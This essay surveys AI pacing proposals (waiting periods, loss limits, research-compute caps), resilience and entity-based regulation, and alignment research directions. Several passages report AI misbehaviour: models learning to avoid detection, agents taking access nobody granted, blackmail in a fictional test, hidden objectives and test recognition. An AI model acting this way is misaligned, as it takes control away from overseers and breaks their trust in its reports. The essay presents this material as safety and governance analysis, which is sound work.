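It is difficult to decide which uses of AI to delay. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei describing recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data, and nobody worries about this. At the other end, a model could build its successor, which would build its own successor, without any human understanding the process. Amodei would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen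 the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. Its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

A wait delays progress by much less than its length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. In the example above, they would work at two-thirds of the new model's speed for 60 days, so they would lose 20 days per generation. With a 14-day wait, they would lose about five. The loss is larger if each new model is a bigger improvement over the last.

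Gould and Bostock (2026) tested a waiting period using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both results depend on that model's assumptions, but the delays are short because the best AI system already in use is only slightly worse than the one being held back, which is true more generally. On these figures, the waiting period would not provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

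Häggström reached a more pessimistic view of the 14-day wait with simpler arithmetic. He assumed that six more generations would take AI beyond human control and that research would stop completely during each wait. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he considers wholly inadequate. Research would not stop completely, so 84 days overstates the delay in Amodei's favor.

These estimates measure how much time the wait would gain. Amodei also describes it as a "control rod", after the rods that keep a nuclear reaction from speeding up. Without a wait, a model could improve its successor within days of being trained, and the successor could do the same. With a 60-day wait, the older model could still make progress, but each new model would be available to speed up the research only after two months. This would give people a chance to notice a problem. That is a better argument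 for the policy than the total delay, but it depends on whether somebody uses the two months well and can stop the model afterwards.

The trigger may be easy to avoid. A company could split one large improvement into several small ones and argue that no model was "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also call a project safety research even though it would help train the next model. To address this, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, in the company. They would have access much like an employee's and would check training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place in banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

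According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the rest of the outline would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Capability thresholds would also stop a company from training or deploying a stronger model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

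Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a halt would let authoritarian governments build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely. He also wants to keep export controls on chips. The two positions are consistent, because American companies have room to slow down only while their Chinese competitors remain behind.

### Pachocki's limits on loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would limit the result of the research rather than the AI systems doing it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most modern techniques draw on intelligence a model acquires by learning to predict a very large body of text. Developers use the model's loss to measure how well it predicts.

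To calculate loss, a developer gives the model text that it hasn't seen in training. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, then

loss = average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. A loss of 0.70 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 50 percent. *Pretraining* loss is the loss of a model that has finished pretraining but not the later stages.

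Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that companies would commit not to cross until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He considers loss a useful measure however much of the research AI has done. If an AI system discovered a better training method overnight, the next model would have a lower loss and reach the limit sooner.

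He expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Loss would now fall through that range much faster than it would have before 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the losses OpenAI had published for its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.02, the width of the range, would take 11 months at the old rate and takes about seven weeks at the new one.

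Small errors in measurement therefore matter a good deal, and companies measure loss differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that each model's −ln(p) values add up to 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second would seem far past a limit that the first had only just reached. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it wouldn't be hard.

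### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published his company's loss curve, but he thinks using loss as a limit has three drawbacks. The most important is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

He illustrates this with combined capability scores for OpenAI's models. The figures appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, though o3 was more capable.

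OpenAI's longer record supports him. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would have more effect now. Even so, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think further training of existing pretrained models could plausibly produce a superhuman AI researcher.

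Kaplan also worries that companies could manipulate the number by changing how they train a model, so that its loss looks worse but the model isn't much weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, and because −ln(0) is infinite, its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but they might struggle with a company that had a plausible reason for using an unusual training method. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

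Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company could therefore obey the limit and end up with a more dangerous model.

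He would keep loss but add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures match the danger much better, but they are harder to use as a strict limit because developers can run most of the tests only on a finished model. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make the results less reliable. A model that has only been pretrained has probably had less opportunity to learn to recognise tests, so there is still a case for keeping loss.

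### Capping research compute

In the AI Futures Project's proposal, Larsen and Dean point out that a policy can slow AI development only by reducing one of its inputs or by making companies use their inputs less efficiently. They propose reducing the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, which requires knowing how much compute goes to that purpose.

The disclosure part of the proposal has four steps:

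1. Each company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, what it was for and how many chip-hours it used.
2. The company converts these hours to a common unit, since some chips are faster than others, and sorts the jobs into categories with the help of AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't improve capabilities.
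4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Larsen and Dean give an example of what a company might report before and after moving compute to other uses:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some of the compute used to serve customers also produces training data, which brings the total for capabilities to 66 percent before the change and 20 percent after it. They recommend a stricter cap of 15 percent, and roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to negotiate something more lasting, such as Plan A or Plan S.

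Going from 66 to 15 percent divides the compute for capabilities by 4.4. Tadepalli uses a formula for software progress that combines labour and research compute. By that formula, losing this much compute would roughly halve the pace if labour stayed the same. But AIs that do research also use compute that counts towards the cap. If AI did all the research and its labour shrank by the same factor, the pace would fall to 23 percent of its original level. The cap would therefore slow progress more as AI took over more of the research, which makes it well suited to the danger Amodei describes.

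A cap set as a percentage also loosens as companies buy chips. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold last year. If a company's stock of chips grew at that rate, 15 percent of it would equal 66 percent of its original stock after about a year and a half. Governments would have to lower the percentage regularly or limit the total number of chips as well.

### The line between safety and capabilities

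A cap on capabilities research requires a definition of capabilities research, but much AI research makes models both safer and more capable. For instance, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents and makes the model a better product.

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield also prefer to count too much rather than too little, but they exempt narrowly defined safety research and product development. They suggest removing those exemptions if regulators find them too hard to judge.

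The strict definition of safety research makes cheating harder, but it forces some safety research to compete with capabilities research for the same 15 percent. A company under commercial pressure might cut the safety work first. A looser definition would protect that work but give every research team a reason to describe its project as safety. The strict definition seems better as long as the exemption covers enough useful safety research, and auditors would have to try it to find out whether it does.

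Larsen and Dean also worry that companies could move capabilities research to compute outside the audit, or misclassify it without anyone telling an outright lie. They would penalize false disclosures, for example by making the disclosures part of a company's financial reporting. They hope executives afraid of signing a false statement would investigate their own staff.

Some companies may accept disclosure before they accept a cap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes publishing how a company allocates its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. The logs behind these figures could also help auditors check a waiting period, because they would record which model launched each research job.

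### What each limit assumes

The proposals rest on different beliefs about the bottleneck in AI research. Each also leaves a company with something it could use to speed up quickly once the limit ended, a problem known as overhang:

| Measure | Assumed bottleneck | What builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The newest AI models, as researchers | Strong models that research teams can't use yet |
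| Limit on loss | Better pretraining | Unused algorithms |
| Cap on research compute | Chips for experiments and AI researchers | Chips that companies could switch back to research |

The waiting period will do little if the previous model is nearly as good a researcher as the newest one. A limit on loss will come too late if reinforcement learning can turn existing pretrained models into excellent researchers. A cap on research compute won't stop the important discoveries if they need hardly any compute. Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little compute as negligible, while Steven Byrnes expects small experiments to produce the next paradigm.

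The cap on research compute looks like the strongest of the three because it restricts both experiments and AI labour, so it depends less on knowing exactly how the loop works. Unlike a limit on loss, it also restricts the discovery of new algorithms. But it requires far more detailed auditing than the other two, and companies could adopt a waiting period sooner.

Larsen and colleagues argue that overhang is a net negative only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the earlier delay, and they don't treat it as a reason to reject a limit. They support a limit on loss even in its current form, and would support it more strongly with restrictions on the algorithms that companies could accumulate.

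### Who slows down, and who decides

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants from everyone. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to the pressure of the race. But Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

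Amodei believes that a leading company can do more by setting an example. He says that other companies often copy a responsible practice once they see it attracting staff. Anthropic has also made a bigger sacrifice by postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. More than 100 additional technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards.

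A company that sets an example still decides for itself how fast is safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The November essay partly meets this objection by proposing binding rules from Congress and giving outsiders the power to block a model. Competitors also have reason to want such a law, because some agreements to slow down together would be legally risky without government support.

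A compute cap might cost companies less than it seems. In Larsen and Dean's example, the capped company has more than twice as much compute for serving customers, so it could earn more from its existing models. This would help only while those models stayed competitive, which again depends on others accepting the same cap.

Competition with China is a harder problem. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The 126-day delay in Gould and Bostock's model would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and the one-year delay from a compute cap would use up all of it. To the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models, they would slow down too and the loss would be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

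In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so no domestic slowdown could be long enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead while the government tried to slow China down.

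## Views that place less weight on inputs: resilience and regulation of companies

All the proposals so far depend on choosing the right thing to limit, whether that is chips, research, data or the speed at which AI improves its successors. Some people think this is a poor basis for policy. One group argues that AI's effects depend mostly on how people and institutions adopt it, so society should prepare for powerful AI and worry less about who builds it. Another group would regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems, whatever methods they use.

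### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the first view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and the use spreads as organisations change how they work. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up the first stage, but the later stages have their own speed limits.

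For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024. Forty percent of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One more complex tool, which the company Epic built to predict sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

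They conclude that AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". If so, it matters much less for safety whether chips or algorithms drive that progress.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean any policy that limits who can get powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They expect such limits to fail because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of building it. MIRI's researchers start from much the same facts and conclude that governments must restrict research as well.

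Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If a few companies supply everyone's AI, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping powerful models scarce would also be badly prepared if one leaked.

Some people who place less weight on inputs prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks an employee into giving away a password. A model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, so training it to refuse harmful requests will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track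 dangerous materials.

Preparing in this general way also makes sense if nobody can predict which harms will occur. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that the harm chatbots did by flattering users surprised most observers, while the widely expected manipulation of elections had not happened.

Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor list would help under almost any view of AI. These include early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press. The exception is promoting open models and competition, which would spread defensive tools but, they admit, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still promote both, cautiously, and be ready to change course.

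A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), considers what serious nonproliferation would require. It estimates that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models and even paid access to closed ones, and would probably need more powers with each new generation of models. The paper compares these restrictions with the failed US restrictions on encryption.

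Resilience has its own political problem. A president can restrict a handful of companies by order, while hardening schools, hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this. Some private money has appeared, since the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

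### Fast progress and automated research

The normal-technology view is compatible with rapid AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce their new research organisation, STABL, and say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They argue that AI executives and the industry's fiercest critics both wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle outside the laboratory.

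They have also become more interested in AI research done by AI. The 2025 essay said that self-improvement might bring unbounded speedups in methods, but that a gradual increase in automation was more likely. STABL plans to test the question regularly. Its founders see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and those where a computer can check the answer, at which AI has improved rapidly. In their first results, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

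That is useful evidence that AI cannot yet replace researchers altogether. It is much weaker evidence against acceleration, because an AI system can speed up a company's research without being able to write a good paper alone. Running experiments, fixing code and improving datasets all help, and the results are often easy to check.

### Developers don't have to wait for anyone

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the 2025 essay, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, whereas the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend years approving a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, many without waiting for their institutions.

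The more important part of the reply is that AI developers face little regulation, know their own models well, and can use a new one as soon as it works. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal while banks and hospitals are still deciding which AI systems to buy. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that companies often use new models for research before releasing them, though the experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration is.

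These internal models can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They may also let the model read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems.

I think it follows that slow public adoption can't be relied on to slow AI research.

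This doesn't settle whether fast research leads to catastrophe, because a very capable model would still need power outside the company to cause one. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations can keep a system from gaining that power by giving it important tasks only after it has proved reliable at minor ones. But the AI Futures Project expects politicians, officials and armed forces to be among the most eager users. A system might also take access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in the incident that worried Amodei.

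Recent evidence also counts against the prediction that adoption will stay slow wherever errors have serious consequences. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. But the same evidence makes the case for resilience more urgent.

Timing is a bigger difficulty for the strategy. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a new capability, so their case on misuse depends on whether the capability helps defenders more than attackers. Some past experience supports them. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and defenders used the same tools to fix their systems. But hospitals and power grids have to adopt defences too, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves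 argue that such institutions change slowly. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, the speed of AI progress still matters, because it determines how long defenders have to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

So this position still makes an assumption about progress. It assumes that even when a model is capable enough to help cause a disaster, some other barrier stands in the way, and that people can strengthen that barrier in time. This is most plausible for biological weapons, which require materials, equipment and practical skill, and less plausible for hacking, where a model can carry out much of the attack itself.

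### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept that frontier AI may need special rules but would apply them to large developers rather than to individual models. They think models change too fast for a law to define which ones are dangerous.

Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the month OpenAI introduced o1, which relies heavily on inference compute. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at maths and coding. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, and a rule based on each model's training would not account for what they can do as a group.

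Better algorithms cause another problem. Suppose a company uses a model covered by the law to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor that falls below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the origin of the design brings the successor under the law, and whether the answer changes if people did half the design work. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to making the whole law depend on the answers, which might vary by state, though they don't claim the questions are unanswerable.

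Other triggers have problems too. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Rules on particular uses can cover far too many people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required an employer to have a risk management plan to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the ad.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, a rule covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier and expect that list to change much more slowly than the models do. They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the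 factory.

Rules for companies can also cover dangers that no test of a single model would find, such as a poorly guarded algorithmic secret or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Companies would report at regular intervals and before any major decision, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a "new" model. The duties could range from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants, and the paper doesn't choose between them. A waiting period or a cap on research compute could use the same trigger.

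### Revenue, spending and internal use

Some laws have moved in this direction, including New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which both use revenue tests. SB 53 also keeps a compute threshold, so it has some of the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. A rich company could escape the law by training every model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

A company that raised billions from investors and used its models only for its own research might have so little revenue that a revenue test would miss it, but the $1 billion spending test would catch it. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research inside a company, spending looks like the better trigger.

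Even a good trigger only determines which companies a law covers. Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both address internal use, but leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined and provide no independent way to verify what companies report. Regulators could enforce a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, only after a company released a system to outsiders. They would therefore have little power over unreleased models, the ones that most worry the AI Futures Project.

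### If small developers catch up

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to try to avoid the rules by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. They think regulators could handle this, because banking and labour law already treat related companies as one, and a frontier developer would find it hard to hide.

Rules triggered by a company's spending have more trouble with small developers. A spending trigger doesn't depend on whether chips, researchers or data matter most, but it assumes that dangerous development will stay so expensive that only a few large firms can afford it. A company could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations and stay far below the $1 billion threshold. The cost of matching any given frontier model also keeps falling. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of algorithm could run on a gaming graphics card, the most dangerous developer might spend almost nothing.

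The small number of companies is partly a result of how AI has progressed. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the reliance on ever larger training runs, which kept the field concentrated and easy to track, is weakening. Entity-based rules work well if the leading companies switch from larger training runs to another expensive method, but badly if the new method is cheap.

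Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They doubt that strict limits on who may possess such models would work without close international cooperation, and they worry that the limits would harm personal liberty. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. They most confidently support a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make now.

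## What each belief implies for alignment research

Limits on chips, research or companies can give alignment researchers more time, but what they work on depends on what kind of AI they expect to align. People who think today's language models will keep improving until they surpass humans have good reason to study those models, while people who expect a new kind of algorithm have to prepare for a system that nobody has built yet.

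### Working on the models at hand

Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, argued in 2016 that "prosaic" AI should be the largest focus of alignment research. He meant AI that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He held this view even though he was sure only that the chance of such AI was above 10 percent. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, so a 10 percent chance of early AI deserved about as much effort as a 90 percent chance of late AI. He thought early AI was more likely to be prosaic. He also expected work on a concrete design to help with whatever came next.

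MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year, likewise called it plausible that future general AI would share many qualities with the machine learning of the time. The research agenda that Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote for this project required a solution to keep working on systems far more capable than any that existed, so a solution couldn't depend on the AI failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

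In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on large ones. On this view, building frontier models is part of the safety strategy. This strategy would make much less sense for a company that expected a different algorithm to replace the ones behind current models.

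Much current alignment research relies on features that today's models happen to have. Monitoring, for example, depends on their written reasoning. Careless training could make that reasoning misleading, since a model graded on it may learn to write whatever scores well. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some of its models' reasoning during training, but concluded that this had probably not made them much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that the evidence removes about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

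Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has become more practical. In 2025 Amodei hoped that researchers could learn to understand AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team now judges its methods by whether they help with measurable safety problems in current models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. That timeframe suits people who expect very capable AI soon and expect it to resemble current models.

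### If a new algorithm takes over

Steven Byrnes thinks most of this work is aimed at the wrong target. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he agrees with other researchers that current models seem fairly nice and are probably not secretly plotting. He thinks this is because they get their abilities mainly by imitating human text, and people who behave kindly in a text don't usually turn out to be ruthless schemers.

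He illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model will produce a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model succeeds with probability 10^-50 and a pretrained one with probability 10^-3. Training on feedback raises this to 10^-2, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 0.3. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten gained, or about 95 percent. The later stages mostly select among behaviours the model had already learned from people.

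Byrnes expects future AI to work more like a brain and to learn from rewards, without direct imitation. It would still learn a great deal about people by watching them, but it would have no built-in reason to care about them. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, the code that scores what it does. If the code penalises bad behaviour whenever somebody detects it, the AI could learn to earn the same reward by behaving well or by avoiding detection. Byrnes thinks a powerful AI would end up avoiding detection.

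This worry applies to language models too, if reinforcement learning comes to shape more of their behaviour. Its share of training compute has grown, as with Grok 4, but Byrnes cautions that most of that compute goes to running the model, and that reinforcement learning changes the model's weights relatively little. He still expects it to make models more capable but somewhat less honest.

In his own research, he is trying to work out what to put in the reward function. He estimates that the genome gives people compassion and a wish to follow norms through the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants to identify those lines and adapt them for AI. He suspects the reward has to depend on what the system is thinking as well as what it visibly does.

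He wants this work to happen well before anyone builds the new kind of AI. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, over two years at most. Part of his reasoning comes from the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he guesses that apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. If developers get close to the best version of a method quickly, a new method won't need decades of refinement.

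A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objects that language models also have a simple core that a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years of research to develop. This is a good objection to the estimate of 30 person-years, and the two-year limit depends on much the same assumption. It is a weaker objection to the advice to start early, because an alignment problem that takes ten years to solve is urgent even if the new AI takes ten years to mature.

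### What could carry over

Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, replies that interpretability, AI control (safeguards that work even if a model is trying to cause harm) and training on feedback would transfer to the new kind of AI. He expects developers to reach it gradually, probably by using language models as components, and to build weaker versions first, so researchers could adapt their methods as they went.

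Some methods depend less on the type of AI than others. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't help if the model doesn't reason in words. But researchers could still compare two systems that differ in one ingredient, or test whether auditors can find a planted flaw. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it; three succeeded. Byrnes himself might need interpretability, because a reward that depends on what an AI is thinking requires a way to read its thoughts.

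Institutions such as outside evaluators, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers could also carry over. They would help most if the same few companies built the new AI, and much less if tens of thousands of groups could build it, as Byrnes expects.

One method he thinks won't transfer to brain-like AI is having a trusted AI check samples of a stronger AI's work. Suppose the stronger AI has spent six months planning a company and has learned from every step. A checker that sees one decision in isolation lacks the context to judge it, and getting that context would mean redoing most of the project. This seems right for long projects, but language models that keep learning on the job would be just as hard to check as brain-like AI.

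### Training data as an alignment tool

Data affects how a model behaves as well as what it can do. The internet has many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that has learned to act as an AI assistant might draw on them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems faced a temptation. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

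The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The rest came from a textbook and tested whether the effect would spread. The models chose the bad action this often:

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Textbook scenarios |
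|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit persisted after later training in how to be a helpful and safe assistant. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The method lowered average scores across seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Developers could get most of the benefit by adding the examples near the end of pretraining, so trying the method takes little compute.

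Choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and these small models never went through the reinforcement learning that frontier models do. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test that fills some of this gap. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. The documents still affected its answers to Tice's questions, but the effect mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and tasks. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Perhaps training on any documents about alignment makes a model pay more attention to it.

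Anthropic had more success when Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained a model on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. This cut the model's blackmail rate in a fictional scenario from 65 to 19 percent, and they report that such gains last through reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on first.

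*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) shows how fragile the effect can be. The researchers had models of up to 110 billion parameters choose crews for trading ships in an invented world. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a fair but costly charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice of crew. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

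Another experiment tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about but never practised. Reading about the charter raised the rate at which the largest model followed these rules from 19 to 53 percent. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them.

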